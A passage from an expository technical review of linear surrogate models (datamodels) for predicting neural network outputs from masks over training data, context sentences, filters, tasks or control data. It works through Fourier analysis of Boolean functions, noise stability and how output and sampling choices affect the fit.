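The weights also helped to choose which filters to ablate for a desired effect, as datamodel weights did for training images. Shah and colleagues corrected the ResNet-50's label for one photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" by ablating three filters. They also lowered its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% by ablating eight, while preserving its overall accuracy. The weights were therefore still informative for a nearly intact network, although the random masks had removed 1,136 filters at a time. But these edits, like the search for brittle predictions, use only the order of the weights.

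### Tasks that a network learns together

In multitask learning, one network trains on several tasks at once, typically to help a target task that has little data. Source tasks can also worsen performance on the target task, which researchers call negative transfer. With k source tasks, there are 2ᵏ combinations, too many to try when k is more than about 20.

*Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) takes its linear form from datamodels but replaces training examples with whole tasks. Li, Nguyen and Zhang draw random subsets of 3 to 15 source tasks, train one network on each subset together with the target task, and record its average margin on the target's validation data. They then fit one weight per source task. Their datasets had between 10 and 164 source tasks. Some tasks were text classification, and others were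 predicting income from US census data, with each region as a separate task.

The rank correlation between predicted and true performance on new subsets averaged 0.8 over 16 target tasks. Li and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate could predict if a subset would help or harm the target. Its F1 score, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, was 0.82 on four census tasks and averaged 0.8 on ten text tasks. Methods that score each source task separately and combine the scores did much worse.

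This surrogate is easier to fit than a datamodel. It has at most 164 weights, and Li and colleagues needed no more than eight training runs per source task. Its output is also an average over many validation examples, which should smooth out some of the irregularities in individual predictions. But Li and colleagues trained only one network per subset, so training noise lowers the correlation.

The random subsets provide little information about particular pairs of tasks. With 50 source tasks and subsets of five, any pair appears in fewer than 1% of the subsets, or about three of the 400 that Li and colleagues used in the census tests. A strong interaction between two tasks would hardly affect the fit, although it could matter a lot to someone who trained on both.

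Li and colleagues prove that the number of subsets needed to estimate the weights grows only slightly faster than the number of source tasks. The theorem covers how quickly the fitted weights approach the best linear weights, but not how well those best weights predict performance. Li and colleagues considered adding a term for every pair of tasks but decided against it because the number of training runs would grow with the square of the number of tasks.

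### Recorded data for a controller

The last case, data-enabled predictive control, is further from machine learning. It steers a machine without an explicit model of how the machine moves. The controller has a table of past recordings, in which each column is a short stretch of control inputs and the movements that followed. At each step, it solves an optimisation problem to find a combination of columns that matches the machine's recent behaviour and continues along the desired path with little control effort. More columns make the problem slower to solve.

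*Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Li, Li et al., 2025) fits a surrogate that predicts the control cost from a mask of which data columns are included. The tests used a simulated ground vehicle with 1,185 columns and a simulated quadrotor with 7,480. A small neural network computes the surrogate's weights from the recent trajectory and the path ahead, so the weights change with the situation. In any one situation, the prediction is still a weighted sum over the mask.

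The fit was tested on ten situations for the vehicle, with 100 random subsets of columns in each. The rank correlation between predicted and true cost averaged 0.71, with a spread of 0.08. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may come from the neural network, which has to predict the weights for situations it was not trained on. The correlation could therefore understate how close the cost is to linear in the mask.

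The subset with the lowest predicted cost had a true cost among the best 15% in eight of the ten situations and among the best 25% in all of them. This is good enough to be useful, but the subset that an accurate surrogate ranks first should beat nearly all random ones. In the driving tests, 90 columns chosen this way gave a tracking error of 0.122, compared with 0.259 for 90 random columns and 0.195 for the full table.

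### The cases side by side

| Source | Parts | Number of parts | Kept in each mask | Output | Measure of fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | training images (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50% | margin, averaged over 100 networks | Pearson, pooled over images | above 0.99 |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | context sentences | 32 to 166 on average | about 50% | log-odds of the original answer | LDS | described as high |
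| Shah and colleagues | filters of a ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 90% | margin | Pearson within each image, averaged | 0.74 |
| Shah and colleagues | filters of a ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 95% | margin | Pearson within each image, averaged | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | source tasks | 10 to 164 | 3 to 15 tasks | average margin on the target task | Spearman, averaged over 16 targets | 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues | columns of recorded data (vehicle) | 1,185 | 3% to 8% | cost of control | Spearman, averaged over 10 situations | 0.71 |

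The results are not comparable enough to rank the cases. The figure for training images pools many images and averages out the training noise, and both choices raise the figure. The other figures are correlations computed within each image, target task or situation and then averaged. The masks also range from keeping nearly everything to removing nearly everything.

Still, a linear surrogate captured much of the variation in every case, although nobody had designed these systems to be additive. The researchers chose linear surrogates because they take little compute to fit and are easy to read, and had no theory that predicted their success. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear in advance why a linear surrogate should work for networks with strongly non-linear interactions. In the multitask work, Li and colleagues say that a rigorous explanation "is lacking".

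### Why training dynamics cannot be the whole explanation

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that training dynamics and implicit bias might explain why datamodels predict so well. The same explanation could apply to multitask surrogates, since a new model is trained on each subset of tasks.

This explanation does not apply directly to sentences or filters. Llama-3-8B finished training before anyone deleted a sentence from its context, and the ResNet-50 finished before anyone zeroed a filter. The mask did not affect training, so a regular dependence of the final network on its training data cannot explain why the output is roughly additive in the mask. The explanation applies even less to the control example, where the mask acts on an optimisation problem and a simulated vehicle, and the only neural network supplies the surrogate's weights.

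Training could still matter indirectly, by producing networks whose parts contribute more or less independently, so that ablations have roughly additive effects. Fitting surrogates to networks with random weights would help test this. But this explanation would apply to the finished network rather than to how the network changes with its training data, and it still would not cover the controller.

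Linear surrogates may fit well for different reasons in different cases. Context surrogates may fit well because most answers depend on only a few sentences, and datamodels may fit well for another reason. Any common explanation would have to rely on a property of the function from masks to outputs, whether that function comes from training, a single pass through a network or an optimisation problem.

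## What must be true of a function for a linear model to fit it?

Saunshi and colleagues answer this question for any function from masks to numbers, so their theory applies to context sentences and filters as well as training examples. They split the target function into terms by how many parts interact, and show that the best linear surrogate reproduces the terms that involve at most one part and misses the rest. They then relate the size of this error to noise stability, which is how similar the output stays when we redraw some of the mask at random. The mathematics comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, which take many on-off inputs and are the subject of a textbook by O'Donnell (2021).

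### Separating the orders of interaction

The single, pair and higher terms in the expansion of Heidari and colleagues overlap, because m₁ and m₂ both equal 1 whenever m₁m₂ does. The coefficient of a pair term therefore doesn't measure the error from leaving the pair out.

Saunshi and colleagues use an expansion whose terms do not overlap. Suppose the masks include each part independently with probability p, and define

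zᵢ = (mᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Each zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. When p is one half, zᵢ is simply +1 if part i is present and −1 if it is absent. Every function of the mask has exactly one expansion into a constant, multiples of the single zᵢ, multiples of the pairs zᵢzⱼ, and so on up to the product of all n. This is the Fourier expansion. If S is a set of parts and z_S is the product of their zᵢ, the coefficient of z_S is

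c_S = E[f · z_S].

This formula works because any two different products are uncorrelated. At least one part occurs in only one of them, and its zᵢ has mean 0 and is independent of everything else, so multiplying the two products together gives 0 on average. Multiplying a product by itself gives 1 on average.

It follows that the squares of the coefficients add up to E[f²], the average squared output. Let B₀ be the square of the constant, B₁ the sum of the squared coefficients of the single terms, B₂ the same sum for the pairs, and so on. Bₖ is called the Fourier weight of order k (not to be confused with the weights θᵢ of a surrogate). The constant is the mean of f, so B₀ is the squared mean, and

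E[f²] = B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ,

Var(f) = B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give short proofs of these facts for p = ½.

### The best linear fit

Theorem 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues now takes only a few lines to prove. Since zᵢ is just mᵢ shifted and rescaled, we can write any linear surrogate as g = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ. The Fourier coefficients of f − g are the differences between those of f and those of g, so its average square is

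E[(f − g)²] = (c₀ − a₀)² + (c₁ − a₁)² + … + (cₙ − aₙ)² + B₂ + B₃ + … + Bₙ.

Choosing aᵢ = cᵢ makes every bracket zero, but no choice of g affects the rest. The best linear surrogate therefore keeps the Fourier terms of orders 0 and 1, and its residual is the total weight of order 2 and above. Its R² is B₁ divided by B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ.

The best weight for part i, in terms of the original mask, is θᵢ = cᵢ/√(p(1 − p)), which equals the average output when the part is included minus the average output when it is removed.

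The proof requires each part to be included independently, but Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size of each subset. With 50,000 images, fixing the size creates a correlation of only about −1/50,000 between the inclusion of any two images, but it also prevents the fit from showing how the output depends on the amount of data.

### How a line absorbs an interaction

Let a and b be two fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let

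f = 1 + 2a + b + ab.

The interaction ab has the same coefficient as b itself, so one might expect a surrogate without it to do badly. But the best linear fit, 0.75 + 2.5a + 1.5b, is close in all four cases:

| a | b | f | Best linear fit | Error (f minus fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

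With u = 2a − 1 and v = 2b − 1, the Fourier expansion is

f = 2.75 + 1.25u + 0.75v + 0.25uv.

So B₁ = 1.25² + 0.75² = 2.125 and B₂ = 0.25² = 0.0625, which gives an R² of 0.97. The linear surrogate fits most of the interaction because ab = ¼(1 + u + v + uv), and its constant and two weights can represent every term except uv.

The absorbed part changes what the weights mean. Adding b raises f by 1 if a is absent and by 2 if a is present. The surrogate gives b a weight of 1.5, the average of the two increases, which is wrong in both cases.

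The same reasoning works for any number of parts. Suppose p is one half, and let Δᵢ be the effect of switching on part i, which may depend on the other parts. The square of the mean of Δᵢ, summed over all parts, equals 4B₁. Its variance, summed over all parts, equals 4(2B₂ + 3B₃ + … + nBₙ), which is at least eight times the residual. Therefore

residual / B₁ ≤ ½ · (sum of the variances of the Δᵢ) / (sum of their squared means).

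Because of the factor of one half and the squaring, a linear surrogate will fit well even if the effects vary quite a lot from mask to mask. If the effect of every part has a standard deviation equal to half its mean, the ratio on the left is at most 0.125, and R² is at least 0.89.

The residual also doesn't show whether an interaction is synergy or redundancy. The two facts that are useful only together, m₁m₂, are an example of synergy, and the two near-identical photographs, m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, are an example of redundancy. Their Fourier weights are the same apart from B₀: B₁ is 1/8 and B₂ is 1/16. The pair coefficients are +¼ and −¼, but squaring removes the sign. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which introduced a method for finding interaction terms, reports redundancy between very similar CIFAR-10 training images and synergy between images of different classes. So the order-2 weight of training is not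 exactly zero, and the question is how large it is compared with B₁.

### Parity and majority

A linear model cannot fit some functions at all. With p = ½, one example is parity, where f is the product of all the zᵢ. It is +1 if the number of absent parts is even and −1 if it is odd. Switching any part on or off always flips the sign of the output, but raises it as often as it lowers it, so the average effect of every part is zero. All the weight is at order n, so the best linear surrogate predicts 0 for every mask and has an R² of 0.

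A majority vote is much easier to fit. Let f be +1 if more than half of the parts are present and −1 otherwise. For three parts,

f = ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ − ½z₁z₂z₃,

so B₁ is ¾, B₃ is ¼ and R² is 0.75. (O'Donnell and Tan print ½ for both Fourier weights, but the coefficients in their own formula give ¾ and ¼.)

For a larger odd number n of parts, one vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. The probability of an even split is also the coefficient of each zᵢ, and O'Donnell and Tan show that it is approximately √(2/(πn)). Squaring this coefficient and multiplying by n gives B₁ ≈ 2/π, or about 0.64. R² falls from 0.75 for three votes to 0.70 for five, and approaches 0.64 as n grows.

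A majority vote counts the parts and outputs only whether the count is above the midpoint. This drastically distorts an additive function, yet a linear surrogate still accounts for almost two thirds of the variance. The estimates for the two ResNets of Shah and colleagues are slightly lower, at 0.57 and 0.53.

### Noise stability

The Fourier weights describe what a linear surrogate misses, but there are too many coefficients to measure one at a time. Noise stability combines the weights into a single quantity that researchers can estimate by running the system on pairs of masks.

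Draw a random mask m. Then make a second mask m′ by going through the parts one by one: with probability ρ, copy the entry from m, and otherwise draw a new one, which is 1 with probability p as before. The noise stability of f is

h(ρ) = E[f(m) · f(m′)].

h equals E[f²] at ρ = 1, where the two masks are identical, and the squared mean, B₀, at ρ = 0, where they are independent. For p = ½ and ρ = 0.9, about 10% of the entries are redrawn and half of those keep the same value, so the masks differ in about 5% of their entries.

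For a single part, the average of zᵢ times its counterpart in m′ is ρ, since the product averages 1 if the entry was copied and 0 if it was redrawn. For a product of k parts, the average is ρᵏ. The different products are still uncorrelated, so

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + … + Bₙρⁿ.

The more parts a term involves, the faster noise destroys it. Theorem 3.1 of Saunshi and colleagues uses this to bound the residual. Subtracting h(ρ) from E[f²] leaves the sum of the terms Bₖ(1 − ρᵏ). None of them is negative, and from k = 2 onwards the factor 1 − ρᵏ is at least 1 − ρ². Hence E[f²] − h(ρ) is at least (1 − ρ²) times the residual, and

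residual / E[f²] ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/E[f²]) / (1 − ρ²).

The left side is the normalised residual. For example, if redrawing half of the entries reduces h by only 5%, the normalised residual is at most 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. A sufficiently stable function therefore has a linear approximation with a small normalised residual.

### How stable a linear function is

This bound is weak because a function can be linear without being especially stable. Constant functions, which Saunshi and colleagues point out count as linear, are perfectly stable, but linear functions that depend on the mask are less so. If such a function has mean 0, then h(ρ) = ρ · E[f²], and the right side of the bound becomes 1/(1 + ρ), which is never below one half. The bound therefore allows at least half of the function's variance to come from interactions, even though the function is exactly linear.

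The bound can fall below 0.1 only if the squared mean makes up more than 80% of E[f²]. So it gives a strong guarantee only when the output varies little across masks compared with its mean.

We get a more useful condition by subtracting the mean. Let r(ρ) be the ordinary correlation between f(m) and f(m′), which is the sum of the terms Bₖρᵏ from k = 1 onwards, divided by the variance. Since ρᵏ is never greater than ρ, neither is r(ρ), and the same kind of argument as before gives

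1 − R² ≤ (ρ − r(ρ)) / (ρ − ρ²).

For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, r(ρ) equals ρ exactly when f is linear. A linear surrogate fits well if keeping 50% of the mask preserves a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the outputs, which is the most that any function can achieve. The functions discussed so far, all with p = ½, compare as follows:

| Function | R² of the best linear fit | Correlation after redrawing half of the mask |
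|---|---|---|
| any sum of separate effects | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 2a + b + ab | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| m₁m₂ | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| majority of many parts | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| parity of two parts | 0 | 0.25 |
| parity of ten parts | 0 | 0.001 |

*Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proved a conjecture called "Majority Is Stablest". If a function has values between −1 and 1 and an average of 0, and no single part of its input has much influence, then it cannot be noticeably more noise-stable than a majority vote.

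For small ρ, this limits B₁ to about 2/π. So if the target is whether a network classifies an image correctly, and the network does so half the time, no linear surrogate can have an R² much above 0.64 unless a few training images dominate. The limit does not apply to the margin, which can take more than two values.

### Measuring the residual without fitting a surrogate

The formula for h also makes it possible to find the residual without computing any of the surrogate's weights. Since h(1) is the total of all the Fourier weights,

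residual = h(1) − B₀ − B₁.

B₀ is the height of the curve h(ρ) at ρ = 0, and B₁ is its slope there. For the coin-flip example, h(ρ) = 7.5625 + 2.125ρ + 0.0625ρ² and h(1) = 9.75, so h(1) − B₀ − B₁ = 9.75 − 7.5625 − 2.125 = 0.0625, as before.

To apply this to training, Saunshi and colleagues draw pairs of training subsets with a chosen correlation, train a network on each subset, and average the product of the two networks' outputs over the pairs. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a version that uses correlations of 0, a small value ρ, and 2ρ. This version estimates B₀ and B₁ by fitting a quadratic with non-negative coefficients to the three averages, and estimates h(1) separately by averaging the squared output.

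The choice of ρ balances two errors. If ρ is large, terms of order 3 and above bend the curve and distort the estimated slope, with an error of roughly ρ². If ρ is small, the three points are so close together that the sampling error is much larger than the differences between them. With N trainings, each average has a sampling error of about 1/√N, which becomes 1/(ρ√N) in the slope. Setting ρ to √ε and N to 1/ε³ makes both errors about ε.

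The number of trainings is therefore proportional to 1/ε³ and does not depend on the size of the training set, because the method estimates only a few averages, whereas fitting a datamodel requires estimating a separate weight for every training example. Ignoring the constant, an error of 0.1 requires 1,000 trainings, compared with the 300,000 that Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. But an error of 0.01 requires a million, so the method is much better suited to a rough check than to a precise measurement.

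For pairs of different subsets, the training noise in the two runs is independent and averages out. But when we square the output of a single run to estimate h(1), we square its noise too, so the residual includes the noise floor. Averaging several runs per subset, as Saunshi and colleagues suggest, reduces this error. Multiplying the outputs of two separate runs on the same subset would remove it.

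### Checking weights that someone else computed

Karchmer and colleagues found a use for the estimator when one party has only enough computing power to measure the residual. Suppose a company pays people for their data in proportion to datamodel weights, and only the company can fit those weights. A contributor can measure the error of the published weights by training on some random subsets, but doesn't know what error to expect. An error of 0.22 might be the best that any linear surrogate can do, or other weights might have an error of 0.022. The company could, for instance, have halved every weight to halve its payments.

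The contributor estimates the error of the published weights and the residual of the best linear fit, which serves as the benchmark, and rejects the weights if their error is much larger than the residual. For p = ½, halving every weight adds B₁/4 to the error, so the contributor can detect this cheat only with a tolerance below B₁/4.

The contributor's work would still grow with 1/ε³, so Karchmer and colleagues move most of it to the company. The contributor sends the company a list of about 1/ε³ training subsets, with a random seed for each, and the company returns the trained models. The contributor then secretly picks about 1/ε² of them at random, retrains those, and rejects everything if any result doesn't match the company's.

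These spot checks will almost certainly catch a company that falsifies many more than 1/ε models. If it falsifies fewer, the false ones make up only about ε² of the models and barely affect the averages. The contributor's own work therefore grows only with 1/ε² and, again, does not depend on the size of the training set.

Karchmer and colleagues prove these guarantees but report no experiments. In their protocol, the surrogate is a weighted sum without a constant, but they compare its error with the residual of a surrogate that has one. At p = ½, where they code each part as +1 or −1, the best sum without a constant has an additional error of B₀, so an honest company would fail the check whenever the average output is far from zero. Adding a constant to the surrogate would fix this.

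### The measured residuals

Saunshi and colleagues estimated the normalised residual for 1,000 examples. It was below 0.1 for almost half of them, and the fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary, where the network is about equally likely to be right or wrong. If a normalised residual of 0.1 meant an R² of 0.9, these results would be good evidence that the outcome of training is close to linear for many examples.

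But the normalised residual divides by E[f²], which includes the squared mean, while R² divides the residual by the variance. For a target with B₀ = 25, B₁ = 0.2 and B₂ = 0.8, the normalised residual is 0.8/26, or about 0.03, but R² is only 0.2 because interactions account for four fifths of the variation between subsets. Most of the surrogate's apparent accuracy comes from predicting that the output will be about 5.

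For a normalised residual of exactly 0.1, R² depends on how far the mean is from zero:

| Mean output, in standard deviations from zero | Squared mean as a share of E[f²] | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 0 |

Subtracting the mean from the outputs before the analysis would remove the problem, because B₀ would then be zero. Saunshi and colleagues do not mention doing this in the appendix that describes their experiments.

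Large means are probably common, since over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by all of Ilyas and colleagues' networks or by none of them. If an image's margins follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, their mean must be at least four standard deviations from zero for the margin never to cross zero in 300,000 networks. The normalised residual of such an image can't exceed 1/17, or about 0.06, even if no weighted sum of training examples predicts its margin at all. If the 1,000 examples were similar to the CIFAR-10 test images, this alone might explain well over half of the residuals below 0.1.

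The poor fits near the decision boundary have a similar explanation, at least if the output is a margin. Suppose the variance is 1 and R² is 0.8 for every example. The normalised residual is then 0.2 for an example with a mean margin of 0, 0.02 for a mean margin of 3, and below 0.01 for a mean margin of 5. The surrogates would seem to fit worst at the boundary even though they fit every example equally well. Training may well be less linear near the boundary, but a higher normalised residual there isn't enough to establish that.

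A datamodel's constant gives it the same advantage in the pooled correlation of Ilyas and colleagues. The advantage is easier to correct for here because the estimator produces B₀ and B₁ separately, so the same networks can also be used to estimate R². But R² is harder to estimate precisely. In the example with B₀ = 25, the variance is 1/26 of E[f²], so measuring the residual with the same precision relative to the variance requires an error 26 times smaller. Under the 1/ε³ rule, that takes about 17,600 times as many trainings. It would be far better to first estimate the mean output from a few hundred networks, subtract it, and run the estimator on what remains.

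### Why would training be stable?

Saunshi and colleagues argue intuitively that training should be stable under changes to its data, but they do not derive this from anything about networks or optimisation. Their theory therefore replaces the question of why datamodels are nearly linear with the question of why training is stable.

An output with its mean subtracted reaches the maximum correlation of ρ exactly when it is linear, so reaching that maximum can't explain why the output is linear. The theory does provide a way to check for linearity with relatively few training runs. It also clarifies what a proper explanation would have to show, which is that the effect of a training example depends only moderately on which other examples are present.

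There is some evidence that individual training runs are not stable. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) studies influence functions, which use gradients to estimate a training example's effect. It finds that these estimates get worse the longer training continues, because the parameters of a run on slightly changed data diverge from those of the original run. The parameters diverge even if training is deterministic, so different random seeds are not the cause. The paper illustrates the result with ResNets and with BERT, a language model.

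Two networks with quite different parameters can still classify an image the same way. But if the outputs diverge along with the parameters, the output of a single run with a fixed seed will vary erratically with small changes in the mask, and the erratic part will have most of its Fourier weight at high orders. Averaging over many seeds would remove much of that part, because a given change in the data shifts the outputs of different runs in different directions. The averaged output could then be nearly linear even if no individual run's output is. This would be consistent with the pooled correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues found for averages over 100 networks. Averaging can't explain the fits for sentences and filters, where there is no training noise to remove.

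Stability over random masks would also not explain the removal experiments, because the residual limits only the average error over all masks. A set of masks with total probability q can have a mean squared error as large as the residual divided by q. A random half of the training set lacks ten particular images with a probability of about 1/1,000, so the mean squared error on such halves can be about a thousand times the residual.

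## How much of the fit comes from the choice of output and of subsets?

The residual of a linear fit depends on which output researchers record and how they sample the subsets. They choose whether to record a probability or a margin, how large the subsets are, and whether all subsets have the same size. Some of the linearity could therefore come from these choices rather than from training.

### Probabilities saturate

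Saunshi and colleagues show how much the output can matter with a test image whose classification depends on M related training images. Let v be the share of these images that the training subset contains, and suppose that the network gives the correct class the probability

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(v − b))).

This is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The probability is one half when v = b, and a sets how steeply it rises. When v is well above b, the probability is already close to 1, so one more related image makes almost no difference. The effect of an image therefore depends on how many of the others are present, which is an interaction. But the log-odds are

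log(f / (1 − f)) = a(v − b),

and v is just the number of included related images divided by M. Each image adds a/M to the log-odds whatever else is in the subset, so a linear surrogate fits them perfectly.

How well a linear surrogate fits the probability depends on how much the log-odds vary between subsets. If the log-odds follow a bell curve centred on 0, R² is 0.98 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.88 for a standard deviation of 3. As the sigmoid gets steeper, it approaches a majority vote, for which R² is 0.64. The fit is worse when the network is confident. With a standard deviation of 1 and a mean far above 0, R² is about 0.58, because most of the variance comes from the few subsets where the probability drops noticeably below 1.

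Some measures of fit don't depend on whether predictions are compared with probabilities or log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to log-odds but compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) against probabilities. The score uses only ranks, and masks rank in the same order by probability as by log-odds. A high LDS therefore doesn't show which of the two is closer to linear.

### Removing a group

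Saturation causes much larger errors when we remove many related examples at once. Saunshi and colleagues derive an exact formula for the average effect of such a removal. Take a random subset that includes each example with probability p, remove any members of a group I that it contains, and average the drop in the output over subsets. Theorem 4.1 states that this average is

p · Σ θᵢ − Σ (−1)^|J| · (p/(1 − p))^(|J|/2) · c_J.

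The first sum runs over the members of I and is the linear surrogate's prediction. It has a factor of p because each member was present only with probability p. The second sum runs over every subset J of I with two or more members, and c_J is the Fourier coefficient of J. Take the example m₁m₂, in which two facts are useful only together, with p = ½. The surrogate predicts a drop of ½ when we remove both facts. The pair's coefficient is ¼, so the true average drop is ½ − ¼ = ¼.

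A small residual limits the second sum only loosely. The bound is the square root of the residual, multiplied by (1 − p)^(−|I|/2). At p = ½, the multiplier is 32 for a group of ten and 1,024 for a group of twenty.

Lemma 4.2 gives a case in which the error really does grow exponentially. Suppose the probability is 1 if more than half of the related images are present and 0 otherwise, and p is above one half. Removing g related images then has an average effect of at least

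(2(1 − p))^(−(g − 1)) / g

times the sum of their individual effects. For p = 0.8 and g = 10, this is 0.4⁻⁹/10, or about 380.

The proof uses approximations that assume the group is a small share of the related images, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer. With 101 related images, removing ten has about 450 times the total effect of ten single removals. But both effects are negligible. A typical subset contains about 81 of the 101 images, so a majority almost always remains after ten are removed, and the probability falls by only about 0.00000006 on average. The error only matters for larger groups. Removing 40 images lowers the probability by about 0.7, while the 40 single effects add up to less than a billionth.

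If the sigmoid has a finite slope and we use the log-odds instead, the second sum in the theorem is zero and group effects add up exactly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest this could be why Ilyas and colleagues, who used the margin, found in their removal experiments that effects grew no faster than linearly with the size of the group.

But Saunshi and colleagues' example assumes an additive quantity, v, and passes it through a sigmoid, so taking log-odds simply recovers v. This explains how a probability can look non-linear when its log-odds are linear, but not why a real network's log-odds would be additive in the training images. Their log-odds also compare the correct class with all the others combined, whereas the margin compares it only with the highest-scoring incorrect class. With more than two classes, the margin's slope can change where a different incorrect class becomes the highest-scoring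 one.

### Why the datamodels use the margin

Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin partly to avoid saturation, and not as a test of linearity. Saturation is worst when the output is only whether the network is right, because an image that every network classifies correctly then has the same output for every mask, leaving no variation to fit.

They also wanted an output that suits least squares, which in its textbook form assumes normally distributed errors. They trained 200 networks on one fixed random subset of CIFAR-10 and checked, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs were normally distributed. They checked correctness, the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) and the margin. For the first three, the test rejected normality for almost every image. For the margin, the results were as expected for normal data.

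All 200 networks had the same mask, so the test measures the training noise, not how the output depends on the mask. The noise could be normally distributed even if the average margin were a highly nonlinear function of the mask. Ilyas and colleagues call the test a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for least squares to work.

They did compare surrogates fitted to the two outputs. Some were fitted with LASSO, and others used the difference between the average outputs with and without each image:

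| Output fitted | Method | Networks | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctness | difference of averages | 25,000 | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| correctness | difference of averages | 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| margin | difference of averages | 100,000 | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| margin | LASSO | 100,000 | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The rank correlation compares each surrogate's predictions with the output it was fitted to. The AUC measures how well the surrogate predicts whether a network is right. It is the probability that the surrogate scores a randomly chosen network that is right higher than a randomly chosen one that is wrong, so 0.5 is chance.

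Switching from correctness to the margin raised the AUC from 0.555 to 0.653 with the same method and number of networks. So weights fitted to the margin predict correctness better than weights fitted to correctness itself. This large gain could have little to do with linearity. Correctness is a single bit that doesn't distinguish a narrow success from an easy one, so each network provides less information. With only two networks per weight, estimation error is severe, and a less informative output makes it worse. Isolating the effect of curvature would require averaging correctness over many networks per subset, or training enough networks to make the estimation error small.

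These scores are averaged over test images, whereas the correlation of 0.99 is pooled. The highest rank correlation is only 0.32, but the comparison seems to use single networks, so training noise would keep even a perfect surrogate's score well below 1.

### Subsets of a fixed size

If a model always predicts the average label of its training subset, fixing the subset size makes its output exactly linear in the mask, because the denominator of the average is then constant. Ilyas and colleagues fixed the size. Saunshi and colleagues also fixed it in their experiments, at 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000, although their theory lets it vary. This choice might produce some of the linearity in both papers.

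The effect is tiny for large training sets. If we include each of n examples independently with probability p, variation in the denominator accounts for roughly (1 − p)/(np) of the average's variance. For 50,000 images and p = ½, this is 0.002%. The subset size averages 25,000 with a standard deviation of only 112, so the denominator is almost constant even when it isn't fixed. For a document of 32 sentences, the share is about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the number of sentences vary, so their results don't benefit from a fixed size either.

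### Random subsets cover a narrow range

The choice of random subsets may matter much more. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 share only about half of their images, but they contain nearly the same number from any large group. The training set has 5,000 images of each class, and a random half contains 2,500 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 34. If the margin varies smoothly with the number of ships in the training data, the sampled subsets cover only a very short piece of that curve, which looks straight.

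Suppose the output is e^s, where s is a sum over 1,000 examples, each of which adds 0.01 if it is present. If each example is present with probability p = ½, s has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The best linear fit to e^s then has an R² of 0.99, even though e^s is strongly curved. The curvature becomes obvious outside the sampled range. The surrogate predicts about 900 for the full mask, where the true output is about 22,000, and about −600 for the empty mask, where the true output is 1.

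The argument depends on there being many small contributions. The next table keeps the maximum of s at 10 but divides it among fewer parts:

| Number of parts | Contribution of each to s | R² of the best linear fit to e^s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.36 |

The curve is the same in every row. With ten parts, random masks spread over much more of it, so the straight line fails.

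The narrow range is therefore a plausible reason for the success of datamodels when a prediction depends on hundreds of training images, but a poor one for context surrogates. In the Antarctica example of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, random masks include all four combinations of the two sentences that matter most. Having many parts also doesn't guarantee a good fit. Interactions seem to account for almost half of the variance in the ResNet-50 of Shah and colleagues, even though it has thousands of filters and the masks removed only 5% of them. Presumably that model's margin isn't a smooth function of a few large sums.

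Even with datamodels, the argument applies only to large groups. A random half of the training set contains from about two to eight of any ten near-duplicate images, which is most of the possible range. If the output is strongly nonlinear in the number of near-duplicates, that nonlinearity will appear in the residual.

There is direct evidence that training is close to linear for small changes to the training set and less so for larger ones. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a later method from two of the datamodels researchers, starts from the full training set and gives each example a continuous weight. The surrogate's coefficient for an example is the rate at which the trained model's output changes with that example's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom randomly dropped 1% of the training data, the LDS was close to 1, while rival methods often scored below 0.4. The score of *MAGIC* fell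 when they dropped 20%, which they attribute to curvature making the linear approximation worse further from the full training set. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, obtained comparable scores for *MAGIC* by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 and retraining it 400 times.

### The weights change with the subsampling fraction

If the target function were linear, datamodels fitted at different subsampling fractions α would have the same weights, apart from estimation error. Comparing the weights across fractions therefore tests linearity over a wider range of subsets than a single fraction covers.

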